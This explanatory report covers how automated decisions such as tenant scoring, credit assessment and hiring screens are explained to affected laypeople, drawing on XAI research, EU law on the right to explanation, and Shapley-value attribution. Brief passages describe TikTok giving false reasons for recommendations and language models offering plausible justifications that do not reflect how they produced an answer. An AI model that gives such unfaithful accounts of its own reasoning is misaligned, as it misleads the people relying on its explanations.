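# Explaining automated decisions to people without technical expertise

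## What counts as explaining a decision to a non-expert?

Research on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) aims to make the outputs of automated systems understandable. Some of it concerns people without technical training who are subject to a decision that a system helped to make, such as whether they get a loan, a job interview or a flat. In some cases the law entitles them to reasons for the decision. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) argue that explanations of AI systems rarely address what these people need to know.

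The word "explanation" can cover many things, as the case of Mary Louis shows. In spring 2021 she applied for a flat in Massachusetts and learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) identifies the service as SafeRent Solutions, which scores rental applicants for landlords. Louis sent references from two landlords showing she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it accepted no appeals and could not override the screening. According to a Guardian article archived by the AI Incident Database, her score was 324, and an 11-page report did not explain it. Louis later led a class action for discrimination, which SafeRent settled in November 2024 without admitting fault.

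Louis might have been asking what information about her was used, why she got a low score despite her record of paying rent, whether the score was right, or what she would have to change to get the flat. Each question needs different facts to answer. In the plaintiffs' account, which the National Consumer Law Center (2022) published, the score counted debts unrelated to renting and left out a housing voucher that would have covered nearly 70% of her rent. That answers much of the first question and gives her reason to doubt the score, but it tells her almost nothing about what she would have to change to get the flat.

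### Why the model is not its own explanation

A company could in principle answer every such request by handing over its model. A trained model is a formula whose numbers a computer has set by working through past cases. To build one for rental applications, developers collect records of former tenants and how each tenancy turned out. A training program starts with arbitrary numbers in the formula. It then repeatedly scores the former tenants, compares the scores with the known outcomes and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The resulting numbers, called weights, usually stay fixed afterwards, and each new applicant's details go into the same formula.

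The word "trained" can confuse people without technical expertise. Schmude and colleagues interviewed a job-seeker who read a question about what data a system was trained on and answered, "I don't understand the 'trained' part. That's just an input, isn't it?" The job-seeker had confused the training data, which describe other people in the past, with the inputs, which describe the applicant.

Suppose a landlord scores applicants with a formula far simpler than any real one. The score starts at 700 and drops by 8 for every $1,000 of debt and by 30 for every late payment in the past two years. The landlord accepts anyone who scores 500 or more. An applicant with $20,000 of debt and three late payments scores 700 − 160 − 90 = 450, so the landlord refuses her. Anyone who can do the sum can see which information counted. She can also work out that she would reach 500 with $6,250 less debt.

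Even so, half of her questions are unanswered. She would have scored 610 with no debt and 540 with no late payments. Either change alone would have got her the flat, so there is no single reason she was refused. She also can't tell from the formula whether the score was right, because the arithmetic would be the same if the $20,000 belonged to somebody else with her name. The weights don't include the cut-off of 500, which the landlord chose, or anything the developers left out, such as a voucher.

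Real models can have from a few dozen to billions of weights. In the larger ones, the effect of each weight depends on many others, so no single weight stands for "debt" or any other named thing. The program code is even less informative, because much the same code could score tenants or sort photographs. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) counts access to code and training data in a system's favour, but adds that this access is more useful to people who can also reach the developers, which a refused applicant seldom can. Someone therefore has to create a separate explanation for her from the model and choose what to include.

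### General and individual explanations, and who asks for them

A general explanation describes how a system works and what data it uses, and is the same for everyone. An individual explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision about one person. (Computer scientists call these "global" and "local" explanations.) In the invented example, the formula is the general explanation and the sum 700 − 160 − 90 is the individual one. The engineering body IEEE grades transparency towards end users from 0 to 5 in its standard P7001. According to Winikoff and colleagues' summary, general information earns only level 1, or level 2 if the reader can explore it interactively. Level 3 requires answers to "why?" in specific cases, and level 4 requires answers to "what if?". Their own scoresheet adds "why not?" and "how to be?". A "how to be?" question is about which inputs would have to change to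 reach a given outcome, like Louis's question about what to change.

Laypeople also want explanations that go beyond individual decisions. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people, recruited at a job agency and at an apartment complex inhabited mainly by retirees, and let them ask whatever they liked about one of two systems: an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' employment prospects, or a health wristband for geriatric care. Many questions concerned matters outside the model, such as why anyone wanted to introduce the system, who was responsible for it, and how someone could get an error corrected. Questions about the data mostly came up only after the researchers had handed out a list of questions drawn up with more expert users. Only six questions concerned how the system would handle a particular case, partly because participants were deciding whether to adopt a system and had not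 just been refused anything.

Four kinds of reader recur in the literature. The affected person is the one a decision is about, and may never have used the system, as Louis never used SafeRent's. The end user operates the system or converses with it, like a clerk who orders a screening report or a customer typing to a bank's chatbot. The operator is the organisation that uses the system to decide and owes the explanation, in this case the management company. Its staff must judge whether to follow a score, and they are also the people applicants will call. An auditor checks many of the system's decisions for errors or discrimination, and has the time and training to use material that would be useless to an applicant.

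These roles overlap, and people move between them. Classifications can also omit a role. P7001, for example, distinguishes end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses, but has no separate entry for the person the decision is about.

The operator's staff may know little more than the applicant. The property manager who showed Louis the flat could not see why she would have any trouble renting it, and one of Louis's lawyers said that even landlords do not know in detail how the score works. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes the same gap in hiring. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen candidates with Workday's software, and every one rejected him. Workday argues that employers make the decisions. Montgomery objects that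 the employers' reviewers see only the finished recommendation, not the reasoning behind it. SafeRent similarly argued that landlords had the final say. The affected person has nobody to ask for an explanation if the vendor denies responsibility for the decision and the operator cannot explain the score.

### Four purposes

People want explanations for at least four purposes, and an explanation that serves one may fail another. The first is understanding how and why something happened. If the management company had written to Louis that the score depends heavily on credit history and that hers was weak, she would have understood the refusal. But she had already given notice to her previous landlord and could not have rebuilt her credit history in a month, so the letter would not have helped her with recourse, which is what a person can do to obtain a different decision in future.

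An explanation can offer recourse without supporting contestation, which means challenging a decision already made on the ground that it was wrong or unlawful. The applicant in the invented example could receive only the advice to reduce her debt by $6,250 and apply again. This advice is clear and she can act on it, but it assumes the record is correct. If the debt is not hers, she will not know that there was anything to dispute.

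The plaintiffs' explanation of Louis's score, that it left out her housing voucher, was useful because it gave her lawyers something to contest. It did not get her the flat. By the time of the settlement, more than three years later, she was living in one that cost $200 more in a less desirable area.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It matters most to end users and staff, and it does not require much understanding of how the system works. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical bird-identification program that, given a blurred photograph, reports that it has found a bird but that the image quality is too low to name it. The user does not learn how the program tells a finch from a sparrow, but knows not to rely on it for this picture. Conversely,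 a clerk with a full and accurate description of a scoring formula may still be unable to spot the one applicant whose score is wrong.

Asking people whether they have understood is a poor test of an explanation. In the interviews by Schmude and colleagues, self-reported understanding rose for 4 participants after the explanations and fell for 6, while 9 became more confident in their decision. Some of the falls may have been a sign of progress, as one participant said that talking it through had made them realise how little was clear. The rise in confidence is less encouraging because it seems not to have depended on understanding.

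### Plausible and faithful

The explanations in the examples so far have been true, but nothing guarantees that an explanation will be. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reflects the process that produced the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms for the reasons that language models give for their own answers, where explanations that are plausible but not faithful are a particular worry. The same distinction applies to any automated decision.

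TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, and these reasons can be plausible but false. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts, so they knew exactly what each account had done, and checked TikTok's reasons against that activity. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34% of its recommended videos with "You commented on similar videos". A user who comments occasionally would have had no reason to doubt that explanation. The comparison shows that the explanation was false, but not whether TikTok's ranking system had a wrong record of the account or the text was unconnected to the ranking.

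An explanation can faithfully report a decision that rests on a false fact. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) therefore distinguishes fidelity from truthfulness, meaning factual correctness, and from domain validity, meaning agreement with accepted professional knowledge. A faithful explanation of a decision based on a false fact is especially valuable for contesting the decision, because it lets a person discover, for example, that the debt on file belongs to someone else.

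An explanation can be faithful to the model but unreadable. Suppose a lender's model adds up the results of 500 small decision trees, each a chain of six yes-or-no questions about the applicant. A printout of an applicant's path through all of them would contain 3,000 answered questions. It would record exactly what the model computed, but she could do nothing with it.

Non-experts notice at once when they can't understand an explanation, but they have no comparable way to notice when it misrepresents how the decision was made. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may be convinced by an explanation full of medical terms when a doctor would see the flaw in it. This is why Winikoff and colleagues consider an invented explanation potentially worse than no explanation, which at least leaves people aware that they don't have one.

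### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the same distinction into a general standard for explainable systems. The final version of its report NISTIR 8312, by Phillips and colleagues, has four principles:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
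- Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

The first principle deliberately sets no standard of quality, so TikTok's remark about comments would satisfy it. The second and third correspond to "plausible" and "faithful", though a "meaningful" explanation must be understood, while a "plausible" one need only be convincing. Accuracy here refers to the explanation, not the decision, so a system can make the right decision about an applicant and explain it inaccurately, or make the wrong decision and explain it accurately.

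Phillips and colleagues accept that an explanation can meet either the second principle (that it be understandable) or the third (that it be accurate) without meeting the other. Their example is a weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!". Everyone understands it and can act on it quickly, but by some measures it is not very accurate as an explanation because it omits the reason for the warning. A long account of a system's internal steps is accurate but hard for most audiences to understand. The report therefore allows different measures of accuracy for different readers and purposes.

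That flexibility is reasonable for the tornado, where the short version leaves things out but contains nothing untrue. It would not excuse TikTok's explanation. Some short explanations are true but still mislead by what they omit. "Your credit history was weak" might be accurate enough for Louis if she only wanted to understand the decision, but not if she was deciding whether to sue, because it leaves out the voucher. How much an explanation can acceptably leave out depends on its purpose, and the operator who writes it may not share the reader's purpose. The report cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that the conflict is often avoidable because in many cases a model simple enough to read directly performs as well as an opaque one.

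Phillips and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable too. A letting agent who had turned Louis down on instinct might have given her a fluent reason that was not the real one. An operator can at least check a model's supposed reason in a way nobody can check the agent's, by changing it in the input, running the model again and seeing whether the output changes.

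The fourth principle covers cases in which the system should not have produced a score. A system meets it by declining to answer when a case falls outside its design or its confidence is too low, as when the bird program is given a picture of an apple or a blurred photograph. The SafeRent settlement imposes a similar limit. Bedayn reports that it bars the company from including its score in certain screening reports, such as those for applicants who use a housing voucher.

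## What does the law say people must be told?

In the European Union, an applicant who is refused can often demand the kind of explanation Mary Louis never got. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. A dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month established what the right includes.

### The €10 phone contract

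*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns an Austrian woman called CK in the court papers. A mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more, but lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new. She sued, and in 2022 the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice exactly what information the agency had to give her.

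The agency had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". The Vienna court saw clear signs that this explanation was false. The information sent to CK showed that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. She could tell something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a poor score with the same remark about equal weighting, she would have had no such clue.

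The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

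The Court of Justice, by contrast, said that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires the agency to explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using CK's data to reach a result such as a credit profile. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A lender that sent an applicant the 3,000 answered questions from its 500 decision trees would therefore fail to meet this standard. A company also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex to explain.

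The judges reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly use their right under Article 22(3) of the GDPR to contest it and express their point of view. An explanation doesn't help them do this if they can't follow it or if it misdescribes the decision. The words "actually applied" therefore matter as much as the demand for plain language, because they require the explanation to match how the decision was made. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one the agency described, the agency must explain how it reached the real one.

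The Court also said that, in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. For the applicant in the invented rental example, it could be a single sentence telling her that she would have got the flat with $6,250 less debt, and she would not need to see the formula. Because the Court said only that this could be sufficient, a counterfactual explanation may not be enough in every case.

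A counterfactual is also based on the data on file, whether or not they are correct. The judgment addresses this through a separate part of Article 15, which entitles people to see the personal data a company holds about them and check that they are correct. Someone who suspects that another person's debt is on her record should therefore ask for both a copy of her data and an explanation of how the company used them.

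One passage of the judgment sets a weaker requirement than the rest. In it, the Court says the company must describe its procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Read alone, that would let a company send only a list of the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release is not binding. Still, requiring the company to explain how it used the data fits the judgment better, because the Court says elsewhere that the right covers the result of the decision as well as the mechanism behind it, and a list of data does not explain a result.

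CK can check the inputs, but the judgment gives her few means of her own to tell whether a new explanation of how they were used is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow her to verify that the decision really rested on it. The Court of Justice answered by restating the duty to explain what the company actually did. It did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a right to the comparison scores.

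If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. The person may receive only part of the information, but should not be left with none.

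The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so the Vienna court had to settle what the agency must tell CK.

### Did the GDPR contain such a right?

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to have a decision explained. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the law's preamble. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create rights by themselves. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but does not mention explanation. Sceptics noted that an earlier draft had included a right to explanation and inferred that the legislators had left it out on purpose.

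The sceptics also argued from timing. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" around the time it obtains someone's data. Usually it has not yet made a decision, so it can only give a general explanation. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words for the information people can request later. If the words mean the same thing in all three articles, a person who asks after a refusal is entitled only to the general explanation she could have had before it. The other side replied that general information is not very meaningful to someone who wants to contest a refusal.

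In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), as Advocate General Richard de la Tour had advised in his *Opinion* (2024). It used recital 71 to interpret the article, so the right did not depend on the word "explanation" appearing in Article 22(3). The Court also compared translations of "meaningful" in the GDPR, which refers to useful information in Dutch, relevant information in Romanian and significant information in Spanish. It treated these meanings as complementary, so information has to be worth having as well as easy to understand.

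### When a score is itself the decision

The right depends mainly on Article 22(1), which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The wording once seemed to let scoring companies avoid the rule by saying that they only calculated a number and that their customers made the decisions.

The Court ruled out much of that argument in SCHUFA Holding (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant asked the agency for an explanation. SCHUFA supplied the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It maintained that the bank had made the decision. On that reading, the agency would have owed no explanation, and the bank could not have explained a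 score it had not calculated. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

SafeRent and Workday offer much the same defence, that landlords and employers have the final say. In the EU that defence would fail wherever these customers rely heavily on the score, which is a question of fact. The German court in the SCHUFA case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan. Heavy reliance would be harder to show for a landlord who often overrode the scores.

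A decision can fall outside Article 22 if a person really weighs the score against other information. According to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a nominal check or routine approval of the system's recommendation is unlikely to be sufficient. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without meaningful human involvement. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about it. Uber has appealed. Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, which leaves room to argue that it extends to other decisions, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not settle the point.

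### Newer rights for borrowers and for people affected by high-risk AI

Two newer EU laws cover some decisions that a person helps make. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) covers assessments of whether a consumer can repay a loan. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

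| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a system in Annex III (except critical infrastructure), with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
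| Who must explain | The company responsible for the processing, which may be a scoring agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the system in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |
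| Start date | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

The credit directive's trigger is much easier to meet than the GDPR's because the processing only has to "involve" automation. A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision. The consumer can also give the lender her view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. Each member state has to write national rules to implement the directive. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) advised on the Dutch draft, which sets out safeguards for lenders that automate any part of the assessment.

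The lender may know little about a score it bought, a problem the Court tried to solve in the SCHUFA case. A refused borrower may therefore need to use the directive to ask the lender what part the score played and the GDPR to ask the agency how it calculated the score.

Article 86 differs slightly from the GDPR in requiring the operator to explain the main elements of the decision, including those that came from a person. If a recruiter rejects a candidate partly because of a low ranking from the system and partly because of a gap in his employment, the explanation must cover both. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most for decisions that people make with a system's help.

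The three laws would treat the people in this report differently. The AI Act would clearly cover Derek Mobley's job applications, because Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Louis's case is less certain because the annex does not name private renting, so her lawyers would have to argue that a tenant score based on credit history is a credit score. The credit directive probably does not cover CK's phone contract, because it excludes ordinary contracts for continuing services that customers pay for in instalments. The AI Act might not cover her case either if the agency really did use fixed, equal weights, because the Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The GDPR applies however simple the calculation is.

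### What the 2026 amendments change

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the requirements for the high-risk systems in Annex III will not apply until 2 December 2027. This delay may not cover Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the duties of the companies that make and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, with the provisions on remedies. If the adopted text follows the proposal on this point, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

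An operator could still object that no system counts as "high-risk" while the classification rules in Section 1 are on hold. The affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. Both readings are defensible, and the second gives effect to the legislators' choice to leave Article 86 out of the postponement.

Even on that reading, the right would be hard to use before December 2027. Article 26 of the Act requires operators to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Article 13 requires developers to give operators the information they need to interpret its output. Both articles are among those postponed. Until they apply, a job applicant could have a right to ask about a system without anyone being required to tell her about it, and the employer might not have the documents to answer her.

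A separate package of proposals, the Digital Omnibus, would change Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission wants to spell out when companies may make solely automated decisions. A company could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), from the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports that the Dutch government warned in late 2025 that parts of the package threatened core principles of data protection. In April 2026, PPC Land still described the political negotiations as contested. The existing Article 22 remains the law unless the EU adopts the proposals.

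### The Dutch regulator's draft

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* sets out what companies' explanations must achieve, but gives little detail on how to write them. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published 31 pages of draft guidance on writing them. It took comments until 26 May, so the final guidance may differ from the draft. In its notice for a workshop that month, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority promised to publish the guidance "later this year". The final version will show how one regulator intends to apply the GDPR, but it will not bind the courts.

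The draft separates general from individual explanations. The organisation must always offer the general one, usually before it makes a decision, for example in the privacy statement on an application form. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), it should cover all the categories of personal data that the organisation may process and the overall weight of each factor. The organisation gives the individual explanation on request. It should state which of the person's data counted as factors, how much weight each factor had in their case, and which intermediate steps, such as a score or a risk category, led to the outcome. It must also connect the data to the decision. The organisation normally has a month to reply, and can take up to two more months if the request is complex, provided it tells the person within the first month.

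An example in the draft shows why the individual explanation matters. A man in Finland asked why he had been automatically refused a loan and learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This explanation has the same form as the counterfactual the Court suggested for CK. He could not change these characteristics to get the loan, but the explanation gave him strong grounds to suspect discrimination. A general statement that the lender considered "personal characteristics" would probably not have revealed the problem.

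How much an organisation can explain depends on its model. According to PPC Land, the draft places models on a range from insightful to opaque. At the insightful end is a formula that prices houses in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. Each extra square metre adds the same amount to the price, and no other factor changes that amount. Short sets of rules and small decision trees are also at this end.

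Organisations can use extra techniques to make the middle group of models at least partly transparent. This group includes large decision trees, regressions with many variables and some neural networks. The techniques may estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision, or search for changes to the data that would have altered the outcome. The regulator is cautious about them, citing a study which found that none of the available techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person concerned, so organisations may have to add further information.

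With the most opaque models, no current technique can connect inputs to outputs well enough to explain a decision. The Court has ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The draft therefore requires an organisation to establish whether it will be able to explain such a model's decisions before using it for automated decision-making. If it will not, the sensible course is to choose a different model or involve people meaningfully in the decisions. A company that waits until someone complains may be unable to give a truthful explanation. The draft links this early planning to the GDPR's duty of data protection by design, which is also the basis for explanations in Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026).

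The draft sets equally strict standards for language. In one of its examples, a lender tells an applicant that she was rejected because she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the suggested replacement, the lender tells her that it has rejected her application and that the amount she asked for had the greatest impact on the decision. The draft also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation.

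The new version is much easier to understand, but it still gives the applicant little information. She does not learn how much she could have borrowed. Naming the factor with the greatest impact can also hide other ways of getting a different result. In the invented rental example, a letter naming debt would be accurate, but the applicant would not learn that she would also have got the flat with no late payments. The sentence works better as the start of an explanation, and the regulator seems to intend it that way. Hogan Lovells describes a layered format in which the person first reads a short overview with the decision, her rights and the most relevant data, and can then click through to the details of her case.

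An organisation cannot meet its duty by asking a language model why it gave an answer. The draft's example is a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, then explains that 3 multiplied by itself makes 9. This correctly justifies the answer but does not describe how the system produced it. In the regulator's view, a language model cannot assess its own parameters or training. The same objection would apply if a lender asked a language model to decide on an application and then sent the applicant the reasons it generated, because those might be good reasons for refusing a loan without being the "procedure and principles actually applied".

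The draft allows organisations to limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but they must identify a concrete interest, not just a general worry, and still explain as much as they can. They must also tell the person that they have withheld information, why, and that she can complain to the authority or go to court.

Many people may never ask because they don't know their rights. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published the same month, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

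### Colorado, California and Australia

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 15(1)(h), although federal law does require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Some states have gone further. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, would have required an organisation that used a high-risk system in refusing someone a job, a loan or a home to state the principal reasons. These included how far and in what way the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before those duties took effect, and passed another law on the subject, SB 26-189, in 2026. The 2024 wording is still a useful model of a duty to give reasons, but what a Colorado resident can claim now depends on the later law.

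California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, employment or healthcare. A business must give people a general explanation before it uses the system on them. If a person asks, the business must also explain enough of the logic for her to understand how the system processed her information to produce its output, and tell her how it used that output in the decision. This is close to the right in Article 15(1)(h), but California's rules do not require businesses to reveal trade secrets and have no equivalent of the European procedure for showing them to a regulator or court.

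Australia's law will cover a wide range of automated decisions but require relatively little disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* lists three conditions for this duty. The organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The program must use personal information, and it must be the case that the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

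A program can fall within the Australian rules even when a person makes the final decision. According to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), the Australian privacy regulator's guidance treats a program as substantially related to a decision if it is a key factor in a person's decision-making. Organisations can also remain responsible when they rely on someone else's system. A landlord who used a tenant score as a key factor would still have the duty even if another company had calculated the score and he had the final say.

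But the landlord would not have to tell a refused tenant why he had refused her. The new duty requires disclosure of only the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help to make. A lender could largely meet it by stating in its privacy policy that it uses a computer program to decide loan applications from income and credit history. Applicants could read that statement before applying, and it would apply equally to those who were refused and those who got the loan.

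## How are the reasons for one decision computed?

A lender that must tell an applicant the specific reasons for its decision about her has to extract them from its scoring model. One way is a feature attribution, which divides the score into amounts credited to each input, such as income. Another is a counterfactual explanation like the one the Court of Justice suggested for CK. Both are normally post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. The lender can avoid much of this work by using an interpretable model, one simple enough that its rules or weights serve as the explanation.

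The model of an invented lender is small enough to check each method by hand:

score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands of euros − 30 × missed payments + 4 × years at address

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 400. One applicant earns €30,000, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for a year. She scores 300 + 120 − 60 + 4 = 364, so the lender refuses her.

Whether an input counted against her depends on whom the lender compares her with. In that sum, missed payments took away 60 points and every other input added some. But every applicant gets points for income, and she got 120 while the average applicant gets 160. Compared with the average applicant, her income counted against her too.

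### Shapley values

One widely used attribution method applies a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide what a group of players earn together according to what each one adds. For a loan decision, the inputs are the players, and the amount divided among them is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group.

The computation starts from that average, which is 465 for all of this lender's applicants. It then substitutes the applicant's own details one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. An input's effect can depend on which details were substituted before it, so the method repeats the process for every possible order (six for three inputs) and averages the results.

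The order makes no difference in this lender's formula, because each input adds or removes points regardless of the others. But suppose the lender also took 20 points from anyone who earned less than €35,000 and had missed a payment. If the applicant's details replace, one at a time, those of a customer who earns €40,000 and has never missed a payment, the score loses those 20 points only when the second of these two details is replaced. The second detail is her income in half of the orders and her missed payments in the other half, so each gets −10 points from this rule.

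The general formula for the Shapley value of an input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and S stands in turn for each group of inputs that excludes *i*, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the average score when the model receives the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference group's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. For income in the loan model, S can be empty (weight 1/3), missed payments alone (1/6), years at address alone (1/6) or both (1/3).

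In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this rule into SHAP, a general method for explaining models. They proved that the rule is the only way of adding up contributions that has three properties: the contributions account for the whole score, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. The proof settles how to divide the difference once someone has defined v(S), but not which reference group to use.

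### The reference group can change the main reason

For a linear model like this lender's, with independent inputs, the Shapley value simplifies to weight × (value − average). (In Lundberg and Lee's printed version of this result the contributions start from the model's constant, here 300. Unless the inputs average zero, they add up only if they start from the average score.)

All applicants have an average income of €40,000, 0.5 missed payments and 5 years at their address. For accepted applicants the averages are €50,000, 0.2 and 6. The refused applicant's contributions are:

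| Reference group | Average score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 465 | −40 | −45 | −16 | 364 |
| Accepted applicants | 518 | −80 | −54 | −20 | 364 |

Both rows are correct. Missed payments are the main reason she falls below the typical applicant, and income is the main reason she falls below the people who got loans. If a letter has room for only one main reason, either would be truthful.

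*Do not explain without context* (2021) finds the same effect in real credit data. It computes SHAP values for one borrower who defaulted, using all applicants, those who defaulted and those who repaid as comparison groups, and the importance of the inputs changes with the group. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the group to fit the question. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her but accepted others wants a comparison with accepted applicants, so the second row of the table fits her question better.

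That still leaves the lender some choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares refused applicants with people whose scores fall in a passing band. It considers two ways of choosing among those people and notes that the Shapley rule gives no reason to prefer either. Recalibrating the model can also change who is in the band. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes a method that needs less computation because it uses a single reference point, such as an average applicant. A lender could pick whichever group gives the least embarrassing reason, so it should choose the group before it sees any results and name it in the explanation.

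Neither row of the table involves the cut-off of 400. Shapley values explain the difference between 364 and an average, so an approved applicant's contributions would also add up to a negative number if the applicant had 410 points.

The simple formula also assumes that the inputs are independent, but people on low incomes may well miss more payments. Suppose applicants who earn €30,000 have missed one payment on average, compared with 0.5 for the whole group. One version of SHAP fills in the missing details from people who resemble the applicant in the details already included. If her income were included first, the expected score would fall by 55 points, 40 for the income itself and 15 for the extra half a missed payment that people with that income average. Another version ignores the link and takes the missing details from anyone in the group, so the score would fall by 40 points. *Statistical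 Aspects of SHAP* (2022) demonstrates that this choice greatly changes the results when inputs are strongly correlated.

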